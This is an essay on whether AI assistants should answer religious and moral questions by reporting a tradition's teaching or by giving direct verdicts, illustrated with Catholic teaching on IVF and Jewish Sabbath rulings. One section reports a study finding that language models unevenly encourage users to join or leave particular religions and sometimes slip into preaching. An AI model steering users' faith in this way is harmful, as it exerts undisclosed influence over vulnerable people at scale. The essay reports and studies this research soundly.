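# Answering from inside a moral tradition versus reporting on it

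## One question and four ways to answer it

People ask AI assistants moral and religious questions. Some belong to a religion and want to know what it requires of them. An assistant can describe what believers think, state the religion's rules, tell the person what to do under those rules, or speak as a believer would. These are different acts, though they can be worded much alike.

Suppose a Catholic woman tells an assistant that she and her husband cannot conceive, and asks whether they may use in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which a laboratory fertilizes eggs with sperm and a doctor transfers an embryo to the womb. She does not say whether she agrees with her Church about such things, or what she will do if the answer is no.

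### What the Church teaches about IVF

In Catholic teaching the answer is no. *Donum vitae* (Vatican, 1987), an instruction on reproductive medicine, gives two separate reasons. The first is that IVF as clinics ordinarily practice it destroys embryos, and the Church holds that an embryo has a right to life from conception. The second applies even when no embryo dies. According to the Church, sex between spouses has a unitive and a procreative meaning that nobody may separate, so a child should come from a specific act of union between its parents and never from a technician's work in its place. The instruction therefore calls IVF "in itself illicit" even in what it terms the "simple case", in which the couple use their own egg and sperm and the clinic destroys no embryos.

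A couple might reply that they have separated nothing. They have an ordinary married life, they turn to the clinic only because intercourse has failed, and they believe the marriage as a whole gives the child's origin its dignity. The Vatican considered this argument and rejected it because a procedure must be judged by itself and cannot get its moral quality from the rest of the marriage. A sincere wish for a child is not enough either, since marriage gives the spouses a right to the acts that lead to children, not a right to a child.

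Catholic teaching judges some fertility techniques more severely than others. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* calls techniques that bring in a donor or a surrogate "gravely immoral", while those involving only the married couple are "perhaps less reprehensible, yet remain morally unacceptable". *Dignitas Personae* (2008), from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, reaffirmed the 1987 instruction and judged fertility treatments by whether they help the conjugal act or replace it. Hormone treatment, surgery for endometriosis and the repair of blocked fallopian tubes are permitted. IVF and its variant ICSI, in which a technician injects a sperm into the egg, are not. The document also encouraged adoption.

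The teaching has not softened since. In late November 2026, Pope Leo XIV sent a message of support to a congress on natural fertility in Madrid. Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV backs pro‐life alternative to IVF* (2026) quotes him on the "inseparability of the unitive and procreative dimensions" of marriage.

The Church presents this teaching as applying to everyone, unlike a fast day, which applies only to its members. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith addressed its instruction to Catholics "and to all who seek the truth", and held that human reason can recognize the respect due to an embryo without faith. So if the teaching is right, IVF is also wrong for the woman's atheist neighbor.

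### The four replies

An assistant that knew all this could still answer her in four ways:

- Attitude report: "Catholics believe that IVF is wrong."
- Norm report: "Catholic teaching forbids IVF, even between husband and wife."
- Detached answer: "You may not use IVF. You may have hormone treatment, or surgery that helps you conceive through intercourse."
- Committed answer: the same words as the detached answer, from a speaker who accepts Catholic teaching and means them as the truth about what she may do.

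The attitude report, "Catholics believe that IVF is wrong", is a claim about people, so a survey can refute it. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025), a survey of 1,787 U.S. Catholics, 83% said that the Church should allow couples to use IVF, as did 71% of those who attend Mass weekly. Wanting the Church to allow something is not quite the same as thinking it right, but these results are hard to reconcile with that claim.

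Attitudes can also change while the teaching stays the same. Catholic News Agency's *Poll* reports that when EWTN News and RealClear Opinion Research polled 1,000 Catholic voters, support for IVF dropped 14 points, to below half, after the pollsters explained the Church's position. So after an attitude report, the woman still has to work out what the Church teaches, whether it covers her case, and whether to follow it. The report can also mislead her, because people often say "Catholics believe" when they mean "the Church teaches", and she can't tell which one is meant.

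A norm report describes rules, so we check it against the documents. The Pew figures don't affect whether it is true. It would be false if the Church had withdrawn the teaching, or if the speaker had misstated it, for example by telling her that the Church forbids all fertility treatment. It reveals little about the speaker's own views. In a passage published by Scientific American, someone accurately explains the Vatican's two objections to IVF, disagrees with the one about embryo loss, and admits not really understanding the other. Believers also use this form. *Bioethics in Brief*, a leaflet from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, repeatedly uses the phrases "the Church teaches" and "the Church considers".

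The norm report doesn't apply the rule to her own case. She can easily do that herself for IVF. It is harder if her doctor proposes insemination with her husband's sperm, which the Vatican accepts only where the technique helps the conjugal act reach its purpose and does not substitute for it. She would still have to work out whether her clinic's procedure meets that condition.

The detached answer takes that step for her, so she only has to decide whether to live by it. It tells her what she may do by the standards of Catholic teaching, without the speaker endorsing those standards. The answer would be wrong if the speaker were mistaken about the teaching or her circumstances. If the Church were mistaken about IVF, the answer would still be correct by Catholic standards.

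Newspapers write this way without anyone noticing. The Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Vatican Statement* lists procedures under an introductory line that attributes the judgments to the Congregation. Each entry is just "No, because" followed by a reason. Because of the introductory line, presumably no reader thought the newspaper itself was condemning test-tube fertilization. An assistant that replies "You may not use IVF" has no such line, unless the woman's remark that she is Catholic serves as one.

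A speaker who gives the committed answer asserts the verdict as their own. If IVF is in fact permissible, the answer is false, however faithfully it follows the documents. In *Can Homologous Artificial Insemination be Permitted as a Licit Treatment*, the Catholic apologist Jim Blackburn (2024) answers a question about insemination between spouses. He states as his own judgment that such insemination and fertilization "are generally immoral", without adding "the Church teaches", and then quotes the *Catechism* in support. A woman who trusts him has nothing left to work out, but if she doesn't, she has to weigh the whole case for Catholic teaching, which is a much larger question than the one she came with.

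### What a moral tradition is

All of these replies except the attitude report assume that Catholic teaching is something more than the opinions of living Catholics. In an influential account, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a tradition as "an argument extended through time", in which people define and redefine their basic agreements through conflict with outside critics and debate among themselves. Mark Washofsky quotes this description in *Re-examining progressive halakhah*, a book on Jewish religious law. A moral tradition, then, is a continuing body of teaching, practice and argument about how to live, with its own texts, authorities and standards of good reasoning.

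The IVF documents fit the description well. The 1987 instruction builds on what earlier popes taught about marriage and answers the couple who appeal to their marriage as a whole. In 2008 the doctrinal office took up a different objection, that the loss of embryos in IVF is unintended and no worse than the losses in natural conception, and replied that in many cases clinics and parents foresee and will those losses. A bare list of forbidden procedures would contain none of this reasoning. Someone who had only the list would be stuck when a clinic offered a procedure that the list did not mention. (MacIntyre had views on how a person comes to master such reasoning, and they bear on whether a machine could.)

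### Inside and outside a rule

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced terms for the difference between reporting a rule and speaking as someone who accepts it. An observer can record that drivers habitually stop at red lights, but the drivers also treat a red light as a reason to stop, and they criticize those who don't. People who accept a rule and guide their own conduct by it take the internal point of view, while those who describe it without accepting it take the external point of view.

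Carpentier, in *Legal Statements*, distinguishes two kinds of external statements. "Radical" ones record behavior and its likely consequences, as when a demographer reports how many Catholic couples use fertility clinics. "Moderate" ones describe people's acceptance of a rule, meaning that they hold it to be binding and criticize one another for breaking it. An example is "The bishops regard IVF as forbidden and correct Catholics who say otherwise."

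Hart's theory of law helps explain how Catholic teaching can forbid IVF when 83% of American Catholics want the Church to allow it. In a small group with only rules of etiquette, a rule lasts as long as the members accept it. In a developed legal system, officials share criteria for what counts as valid law, which Hart called the rule of recognition, and a law can meet those criteria even if most citizens dislike it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* summarizes his view, such criteria are law wholly because officials embrace them as worth following. The Catholic Church is more like the legal system than the etiquette group because it has a recognized teaching authority, the Magisterium. A norm report about IVF is true because of what the Magisterium has issued. The comparison is looser for Judaism and Islam, where qualified scholars can reach different rulings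 and no single office decides between them.

In Hart's division, attitude reports and norm reports are external and committed answers are internal. But a committed answer requires more than Hart's internal point of view. He thought a person could accept a rule out of tradition or mere convention, without moral conviction, whereas someone who gives the woman a committed answer must believe it. The detached answer doesn't fit neatly into the division, because the speaker talks like an insider without necessarily being one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz introduced the category of detached statements for such cases.

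### How an assistant comes to have a default way of speaking

Which reply the woman gets depends on how a developer trained the model and on who set up the assistant she is using.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. That text can include Vatican instructions, apologists' columns, newspaper summaries and survey reports, so the model can learn to produce all four forms. At this stage it has no settled way of writing, so if it is given the opening of a parish newsletter, it will tend to continue the newsletter.

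The developer then trains the model further on preferred answers. People write sample replies, or compare two replies and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they wrote or chose. Some developers also write down principles and have a model do part of the grading. If the graders tend to prefer "Catholic teaching holds that" to "You may not", the model learns to attribute moral claims to a tradition, even on questions that no grader saw. This can happen even if no one at the company decided how the assistant should talk about religion, because a general preference for cautious or balanced replies might be enough.

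Instructions come last. An operator, the company or group that offers the assistant to its users, can give the assistant instructions before every conversation. A diocese could tell it to answer in line with the Magisterium, and a fertility clinic could tell it to avoid religion. The user's words also matter, and this woman has said that she is Catholic. If she had asked only whether it is all right to use IVF, and the operator had given no instructions on the point, she would have received the default response, whose manner comes from training alone.

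Presenting every doctrine as somebody's view might itself express a liberal stance, one that treats moral and religious doctrines as options for individuals to choose among, without assuming that any of them is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* recounts MacIntyre's argument that liberalism began by rejecting tradition in the name of universal reason and ended up as one more tradition. If he is right, a speaker who only reports doctrines also speaks from within a tradition. Does reporting what the Church teaches express that liberal stance, or can a report be neutral? And if an answer from inside her tradition would serve the woman better, can a language model reason its way to one, or can it only repeat what insiders have already written?

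## The case for reporting in the third person

People who want an assistant to write "Catholic teaching forbids IVF" rather than "you may not use IVF" want it to name who holds a contested moral or religious claim whenever it states one. Attitude reports and norm reports both do this. American public schools and Wikipedia adopted the practice long ago because they serve people of every religion and of none, and an assistant's users are at least as mixed.

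### Schools and Wikipedia

In the early 1960s, Pennsylvania law required public schools to open each day with at least ten verses of the Bible, read without comment. The Schempps, a Unitarian family, sued. In *Abington School District v. Schempp* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the readings were a religious exercise, which the state could not conduct. Justice Tom Clark wrote for the majority that schools could still study the Bible or religion "objectively as part of a secular program of education". In a concurring opinion, Justice Arthur Goldberg distinguished the teaching *of* religion from teaching *about* it.

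Teachers then had to work out how to talk about religion in class. Many have relied on *A Teacher's Guide to Religion in the Public Schools* (1999) from the First Amendment Center. The guide describes the school's approach as academic, not devotional, so pupils learn what religions hold without being pressed to accept any of it. It notes that many teachers keep their own beliefs out of a lesson by using phrases such as "most Buddhists believe" and "according to the Hebrew scriptures". The guide recommends these phrases together, although the first is an attitude report and the second is closer to a norm report. If a pupil asks about the teacher's own religion, the teacher may decline to answer or answer briefly.

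The rule applies to a devout teacher as much as to an atheist. A Baptist who tells her class that Muslims regard Muhammad as the last prophet doesn't betray her own faith or insult theirs. She speaks that way because of her job, and defenders of attribution think an assistant's job is much the same.

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, volunteer editors state uncontested facts plainly and attribute contested claims to the people who make them. The policy illustrates this with an invented religion, Frisbeetarianism. Some of its sects have kept an old tenet that others gave up after historians examined it. An editor should report what each sect believes without saying which is right. An article should not even state that genocide is evil, though it may report that a named person called it evil. Wikipedia's style guidance also advises against vague attributions like "some people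 say", since readers can't check them.

Reporting in the third person lets editors who will never agree on whether Muhammad was a prophet agree on the sentence "Muslims regard Muhammad as the last prophet" and continue writing the article.

### OpenAI's rule for its models

OpenAI has a similar default in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It revised the document on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

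An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows what the company meant by objectivity on moral questions. If a user asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the model was generally meant to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It was to give the strongest arguments for each significant view, with more attention to views that had wider acceptance or better evidence. One sample question was about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explained why communities value these councils and why some of their rulings have been criticized. The answer that OpenAI marked as a violation suggested that modern courts should replace the councils.

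OpenAI did not go as far as Wikipedia. If a user asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model was to say clearly that both are wrong. The company also let others turn off the default. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model replies "No" and argues for that position.

Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. Neither version is a record of what the models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the document.

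### When the assistant does not know who is asking

People often ask an assistant questions without saying anything about themselves. "Is it wrong to use IVF?" could come from a Catholic, a Methodist married to a Catholic, a nurse with Catholic patients, or a student writing an essay. "Catholic teaching forbids IVF" is true whoever is asking, but "You may not use IVF" suits only someone who wants to live by that teaching.

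Mistakenly giving a report is also easier to fix than mistakenly giving a verdict. Someone who wanted a direct verdict and got a report can often apply it to her own case in a moment, but if the assistant has applied the wrong religion's rules to her without saying so, she may never find out.

But the woman in the IVF example has said that she is Catholic, so the assistant can no longer claim not to know her tradition. Many assistants also keep memories of earlier conversations, so they increasingly know such things without being told again. Mowshowitz describes several new pages in OpenAI's 2026 document on using context and a user's history, with a caution against overgeneralizing from them.

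A defender of attribution can reply that "I'm Catholic" doesn't tell the assistant how she stands toward the Church. Most American Catholics in the Pew survey wanted the Church to allow IVF. She may want permission, or she may want to know the official position so she can weigh it against her doctor's advice. This uncertainty is a good reason to begin with attribution, but the assistant could ask her what she wants, and her answer would weaken that reason for continuing with it.

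OpenAI's rule doesn't obviously settle her case, because she has mentioned her religion but hasn't explicitly asked for a Catholic perspective. A model could treat the remark as a request for an answer by Catholic standards, or as background that leaves the objective default in place.

### Driving to synagogue on the Sabbath

Even a user who names her religion may not have said enough. Suppose a woman says she is Jewish and lives five miles from her synagogue, and asks whether she may drive there on Saturday morning.

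Halakha, or Jewish religious law, prohibits 39 categories of work on the Sabbath, which lasts from Friday evening to Saturday night. Kindling a fire is one of them, and a gasoline engine burns fuel as it runs. Orthodox authorities therefore forbid driving, even to services. In their view, a person who can't walk there should pray at home. This is one reason Orthodox families tend to live close to their synagogues.

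Conservative Judaism also treats halakha as binding, but gives its rabbis more room to adapt it. By 1950 many American Jews had moved to suburbs where the nearest synagogue was too far to walk to. That year the law committee of the movement's rabbinical association adopted a ruling by Rabbis Morris Adler, Jacob Agus and Theodore Friedman. It permits a family living beyond reasonable walking distance to drive to synagogue on Saturday, but only for services, and describes such a trip as an expression of loyalty to the faith. The rabbis weighed the restriction on driving against communal worship, which they feared many suburban families would otherwise lose. Some Conservative rabbis disagreed, and the law committee of the movement's Israeli branch later ruled against driving.

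"Judaism forbids driving to synagogue" and "Judaism permits driving to synagogue" are both bad norm reports because neither names the body that ruled. An accurate report would say that Orthodox authorities forbid it, while the American Conservative movement's 1950 ruling permits it for people who live too far away to walk. The American Academy of Religion, the main scholarly association in the field, gives schoolteachers similar advice in its 2010 guidelines, which include the internal diversity of religions among the basic things pupils should learn.

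If an assistant gave one ruling and left out the other, it would be deciding a dispute for a great many Jews at once that their rabbis have not resolved, and no one has given it the authority to do that. For defenders of attribution, this is perhaps the most concrete danger of direct answers, because the user might not realize there was another ruling.

Because of the disagreement, though, an assistant needs to be precise about whose ruling it is giving, and it can do that without staying in the third person. It could tell her, "You may drive if you follow the 1950 ruling, but not if you follow Orthodox authorities." That addresses her directly without hiding the disagreement. If she then mentions that she belongs to an Orthodox congregation, the assistant would leave out the Conservative ruling.

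A bare list of rulings can also mislead her by suggesting that she may choose whichever she likes. By Orthodox standards, a member who follows the Conservative ruling because it is convenient has broken the Sabbath. A careful report would have to add that Orthodox rabbis don't recognize the 1950 ruling and expect people to take such questions to their own rabbi.

Traditions also don't disagree about everything. Orthodox and Conservative authorities both hold that saving a life overrides the Sabbath, so a man having a heart attack should go to the hospital by car. The Catholic Church has an official answer on IVF, even though many Catholics dislike it. Internal disagreement gives an assistant a strong reason to hold back on whether to drive to synagogue, but hardly any reason to hold back on the other two questions.

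### Sounding like a believer

A rabbi who tells a congregant to walk rather than drive on Shabbat follows the same rule himself, but a language model doesn't observe Shabbat. If it writes "we don't drive on Shabbat", the user may wrongly take it for a fellow Jew. Defenders of attribution regard this as a matter of honesty, so they would object to the sentence even if the ruling were correct.

Models sometimes write as though they had a religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) presented models with people who felt drawn to a new religion. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick advised a lifelong Catholic who was leaning toward agnosticism to explore the doubts through prayer and scripture. In one reply, xAI's Grok 4.20 began a sentence by attributing an idea to Christians but ended it as if preaching, suggesting that the attraction might be "what Christians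 call grace—God initiating the relationship".

This argument applies only to the committed answer. A secular professor of Jewish law can tell an observant colleague, "You can't drive to that, it's on Saturday," and nobody thinks she has become religious, because her answer is detached. An assistant that says "You may not use IVF" in the same detached way isn't professing a faith either.

Defenders reply that the professor's colleague knows her, whereas the user has only the words, which are the same whether or not the speaker believes them. This worry is reasonable, particularly when the user is lonely or grieving and the assistant writes warmly. An opening phrase such as "By Catholic teaching" would largely address it, much as the introductory line did in the Los Angeles Times. But "By Catholic teaching, you may not use IVF" is very close to a norm report, so the two sides would then disagree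 only about a few words.

### One system and a billion users

The Schempp family objected to a state government conducting prayers in front of children who had little choice about being there. An AI company has no such power over its users, but it has far more of them than any school system. A priest who pressures a doubter affects one person, and the minister across the street may urge the opposite. A widely used model brings the same tendencies to every conversation, and Israelsen and colleagues estimate that five leading AI providers have more than 1.5 billion weekly users. When OpenAI explained its default of objectivity in 2025, it wrote that an assistant's purpose is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

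The study by Israelsen and colleagues gives some idea of what can happen when models advise people who are between faiths. The researchers tested 20 models from eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, on 14 categories of belief, among them Catholic, Sunni, Jewish, Sikh, atheist and agnostic. In each test, a simulated user claimed to have belonged to one group for life, reported feeling drawn toward another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The researchers tested each model on every pair of groups in both directions, such as a Catholic drawn to Buddhism and a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism, for a total of 182 ordered pairs and 3,640 replies.

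GPT 5.4 then scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people independently scored a sample of 28 replies, and the model's score was within a point of the human consensus in 88% of the comparisons.

For each religion r, the researchers compared J_r, a model's average score when the user wanted to join it, with L_r, its average score when the user wanted to leave. A model's asymmetry is the average size of the gap over all R religions:

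Asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J_r − L_r|

A model that encouraged every conversion equally would score zero, and so would one that urged equal caution every time. The researchers consider both policies defensible. They were looking for a model that encouraged people to join one religion and to leave another.

All 20 models did this to some degree. On average, they most favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least favored Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Relative to Catholicism, the odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses and 17% lower for atheism.

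The models disagreed a good deal, which these averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored Buddhism, while Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 strongly disfavored it. For nine of the 14 groups, the models fell short of the three-quarters agreement the researchers required for a consensus. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of any kind, while the others tended to encourage them. Because the patterns differ so much between models, the researchers suspect that training after the initial text-prediction stage plays a large part.

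Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the asymmetries bias. Religions differ in how much they demand of members and in how open they are to converts, and a good adviser might mention these differences. If a model warns a prospective Jehovah's Witness about the consequences of leaving later, the warning may be accurate. The test was also artificial, since each user sent a single message with no history. The scoring instructions framed the task as detecting bias, which may have affected the results.

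The study has a more serious limitation as evidence for attribution. The researchers asked models for their thoughts and had no comparison group of models told to report what each religion teaches, so the study can't show that reporting would have been more even. Some replies give reason to doubt it. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that former members "consistently report high psychological costs of leaving". The model attributed that claim, but its reply also included its own assessment of the organization, and the reply received a 1, the most discouraging score on the scale. Choosing whom to quote can steer a reader as surely as giving advice can. The researchers also suspect that a dispassionate, factual style may increase a model's influence, since earlier studies traced part of language models' persuasiveness to their use of facts and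 figures.

One remedy is to judge the answer by how people on each side receive it. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) considers objectivity too incoherent to be useful. He proposes that an answer on a controversial topic is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage approves on each side. He had politics in mind, but the test can also be applied to religion. Jehovah's Witnesses would probably not approve of Sonnet's reply, even if its account of former members is accurate. The test is harder to apply when there are many sides, as there are in religion.

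An assistant could also avoid favoring one religion by answering Catholics according to Catholic teaching and Muslims according to Islamic law. This would give each user the same service without staying in the third person. The policy is harder to apply to conversion, because the user is involved with two traditions that may judge the move quite differently. Reporting both views seems right in that case. The woman asking about IVF isn't in that position, so the conversion results are weaker evidence about how an assistant should answer her.

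A company that relies on attribution for fairness also has to decide which questions are contested enough to need it. In a sample exchange from OpenAI's 2025 document, a married user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with a spouse. The approved reply begins "Yes, it's perfectly okay" and then mentions consent and each partner's comfort. It doesn't mention Catholic teaching, which condemns pornography without an exception for married couples and would presumably lead to a different answer. A Catholic reader might wonder why her Church's view of euthanasia is included among the perspectives but its view of erotica isn't. Some critics go further and charge that attribution is itself partisan.

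## The charge that reporting keeps an outside liberal stance

Some critics think an assistant takes a side whenever it writes "Catholics believe" or "Catholic teaching forbids", even if every word is accurate. They argue that such sentences take the liberal stance by presenting religions as options that a person looks over from outside. They have three independent reasons, which concern the word "believe", the kind of reader that a survey of positions addresses, and the choice of which claims to attribute.

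### What the word "believe" does to a duty

Critics complain that an assistant that always reports on a moral tradition never discusses the duties that a member would ask about. It talks like a neighbor who says "Muslims believe they must fast in Ramadan," which is a statement about Muslims, while a Muslim father who tells his grown son "You must fast in Ramadan" is talking about the duty itself.

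Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a Canadian scholar of Islam and comparative religion, argued that English speakers once used "believe" quite differently. Fuchs (2009), in *Bracketing [Belief]*, describes three changes that Smith found. Until the 17th century people almost always believed a person, meaning they trusted that person, while since the 18th they have almost always believed a proposition. People also used to commit themselves by saying "I believe", and according to Smith the merely descriptive "they believe" was still rare in Shakespeare's time. The word also gradually lost its association with truth and came to suggest that a claim was doubtful or even false.

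"Catholics believe that IVF is wrong" has all of the later features. It is about a proposition, is in the third person, and hints that the speaker wouldn't vouch for the claim. First Things' *Faith* quotes Smith's own caricature of the change. A worshipper who said "I believe" used to take God's reality for granted and pledge loyalty to him. Someone who reports another person's belief today takes God's uncertainty for granted and adds that "the idea of God is part of the furniture of his mind".

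The anthropologist Jean Pouillon noticed that the French verb *croire* ("to believe") can imply a similar doubt. Someone who believes in a friend would not say he believes in the friend's existence, because he has no doubt about it. Pouillon thought the Dangaleat, a people of Chad, had the same attitude to their spirits, whose existence was as plain to them as the fact that a thrown stone falls. Stringer (1996), in *Towards a Situational Theory of Belief*, found this attitude among members of an independent Christian fellowship in Manchester, who told him that they knew God existed and kept the word "believe" for trusting God. Writing that they "believe God exists" would make them sound less certain than they were.

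Other anthropologists doubted that the concept of belief applies across cultures at all. Rodney Needham argued that belief, unlike imagination, is not a capacity all humans share, and that our idea of it grew out of the history of one word in Judaism and Christianity. Malcolm Ruel traced part of that history. He found, as First Things' *Faith and belief* relates, that the Hebrew root had described the reliability of a servant or a witness, and the trust between God and a people bound by covenant. The related Greek words concerned honoring an agreement. Stringer explains that Christians then made belief central because holding that Jesus was the Son of God set them apart. They wrote creeds, and the Reformation added the doctrine of justification by faith. By the 19th century, European scholars were looking for beliefs in every religion they studied.

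Researchers who looked for religious beliefs did not always find them. When the anthropologist Martin Southwold asked Buddhist villagers in Sri Lanka what Buddhism was, they said it meant not killing animals. Jonathan Lanman, writing in The Immanent Frame's *belief* (2020), recalls asking people in Tokyo whether they believed in the *kami*, the spirits honored at Shinto shrines. People commonly answered that they had never really thought about it, even if they visited shrines regularly.

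Jewish and Islamic law are much more explicit than this about God, but they too put conduct at the center. Smith himself thought that faith took the form of doctrine among Christians and of law among Jews and Muslims. The Jewish woman who lives five miles from her synagogue asked about a rule. "Orthodox Jews believe that driving on the Sabbath is wrong" is a true reply but an odd one, rather like telling a learner driver that motorists believe in stopping at red lights. By Orthodox standards, the rule applies to her even on a Saturday when she is full of doubt.

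Several scholars think this criticism has gone too far. *'Belief' and Anthropology, in Use and in Theory* (2023) checks the standard objections against how anthropologists historically used the word and concludes that the objections are pseudo-problems. In *Adventures in "belief"*, Tomlinson (2023) calls the critique a truism in need of re-evaluation. Lanman points out that cognitive scientists mean something modest by belief, roughly treating some information as true when one thinks and acts. In that sense, a woman who walks to synagogue because it is Saturday has beliefs about the Sabbath. The Religious Studies Project's *A Brief Re-Examination of the Concept of Belief* observes that even a god who cares only about correct ritual needs worshippers who think he exists.

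These replies are convincing about whether non-Christians have beliefs, but they do little to defend the assistant. The woman would complain that she asked what she may do and heard about other people's opinions, not that she has no beliefs. This history also counts only against reports that mention someone's state of mind, and "Orthodox authorities forbid driving on the Sabbath" doesn't mention one.

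### Catholic opinion and Catholic teaching on contraception

An attitude report and a norm report can diverge widely, as they do on contraception. In the encyclical *Humanae vitae* (1968), Pope Paul VI taught that every act of intercourse between spouses must remain open to new life. He ruled out anything a couple does before, during or after intercourse to prevent conception. He allowed couples with serious reasons for avoiding a pregnancy to limit intercourse to the infertile days of the cycle. His successors have upheld the teaching.

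Most American Catholics disagree with the Church's teaching against contraception. In the 2025 Pew survey, 84% said that the Church should allow birth control. In a 2016 Pew survey, only 8% of Catholics called contraception morally wrong.

Catholic teaching forbids contraception, but the statement "Catholics believe that contraception is wrong" is false of most American Catholics. An assistant could correct it to "Most American Catholics see nothing wrong with contraception," which is accurate but would serve some users worse. A woman who wanted to know what her Church requires could easily take the correction for permission.

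Opinions within a congregation may be inconsistent. Stringer sat with seven members of a traditionalist Anglican church in Manchester as they discussed death. Some said a requiem mass was important for relatives who had died, assuming it would help the dead reach heaven. Then someone mentioned reincarnation, and nearly everyone said it was important to their own idea of what would happen to them. Nobody seemed to notice a conflict. "Anglicans believe in reincarnation" would have been a fair report of the attitudes in that room, but it would not have helped anyone who wanted to know Anglican doctrine.

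In *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*, Oakes (1996) argues that liberal cultures are drawn to such surveys because polling people on a moral question suggests that morality is only opinion. He adds that counting the murders in Detroit doesn't repeal the Ten Commandments. The comparison is a bit unfair to Catholics who use contraception, because many of them think the Church is mistaken, while few murderers think that of the commandment. Some of these Catholics appeal to the "sense of the faithful", a Catholic doctrine which holds that believers as a body help recognize the truth. The Vatican has replied that this sense is not the same as majority opinion. A poll can't settle this dispute over what counts as evidence within Catholicism.

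### The reader as a chooser

If Alasdair MacIntyre's argument works, it applies to norm reports too. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he held that people learn what counts as a good reason from the community that teaches them to reason. As Lutz explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (2019), members of one tradition may agree that a rival is irrational, but they are using standards that their own predecessors worked out, and nobody has a disinterested position from which to judge both.

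Liberal philosophers thought they had found a standpoint outside any tradition. They looked for principles of justice that any rational person would have to accept, whatever his upbringing, but never agreed on what the principles were. In MacIntyre's account, this endless debate, carried on in political institutions with real power, turned liberalism into a tradition with its own standards and history, like the Aristotelian and Augustinian traditions he also discusses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought everyone who struggles with a moral question does so from within some tradition, whether or not they realize it.

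In his Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh, published as *Three Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry* (1990), MacIntyre described the habit of mind he was attacking. His example was the ninth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (1875–1889). Encyclopaedists, as he called thinkers of this type, assume that all educated people share one standard of reason and can use it to assess the customs and creeds of mankind. They present the latest conclusions of their own culture as though those conclusions had no history. According to the book's summary, Lord Gifford, who endowed the lectures, thought we should evaluate a tradition by our own standards, whereas St. Augustine's followers think we must learn from the tradition how to evaluate ourselves.

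An assistant that will summarize any creed on request, in the same even tone, is probably the closest thing to the ninth edition built since. Suppose the Catholic woman asks it about the pill, and it answers that the Catholic Church forbids contraception, most Protestant churches permit it, Orthodox rabbis permit some methods in some circumstances, and many secular ethicists leave it to the couple. These are mostly norm reports, and all are true. But listing them side by side treats her as if she stood outside all four positions and were about to pick one.

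Rynhold (2025), in *Alasdair MacIntyre*, describes the sort of person who would fit that reply. On MacIntyre's reading, liberal philosophy treats the self as an "atomistic unencumbered 'chooser'" who exists before any commitments and then selects them. Rynhold finds the opposite view in Judaism and quotes Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi: "Jews do not choose the commands by which they are bound." A survey of views about the Sabbath therefore suggests to an Orthodox woman that her obligations depend on her decision, which her tradition denies, even though no sentence in the survey says so.

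A defender of attribution should concede part of this charge, but some users really are choosing. The student writing an essay stands outside all four positions, and perhaps so does the Methodist married to a Catholic. Fuchs notes that the Catholic Church itself demands a freely made act of faith, so the idea that faith involves a choice is not a liberal invention. However, someone who has made that act is not supposed to then choose among the Church's moral rules one at a time, which is what the four-sentence reply invites the Catholic woman to do.

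The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different answer in his London Review of Books review of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*. He accepted that liberals had misunderstood themselves, but noted that MacIntyre finds the same failing in every other tradition he discusses. If liberalism is a tradition, it deserves the same patience as the rest. Williams added that even if impartiality is a fantasy, it might serve conversation between traditions better than open partiality. An AI company could adopt this defense, but it would have to stop describing its default as a view from nowhere and say that it chose a liberal practice because that practice serves a mixed public well.

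Williams also doubted that the differences between traditions go as deep as MacIntyre thought. People can disagree about whether patriotism is a good reason for acting without disagreeing about what reasoning is. He asked how we could understand people in another tradition if we shared no standards of rationality with them.

MacIntyre accepted that outsiders may speak about a tradition. In a passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, he writes that to understand another tradition is to attempt "the kind of account which an adherent would give". He thought this took something like learning a second first language. A single report of a norm can be a modest attempt at such an account, particularly if it includes the reasons. "The Church forbids contraception because it holds that nobody may separate the unitive and procreative meanings of sex" is much closer to what a priest would say than one line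 in a list of four.

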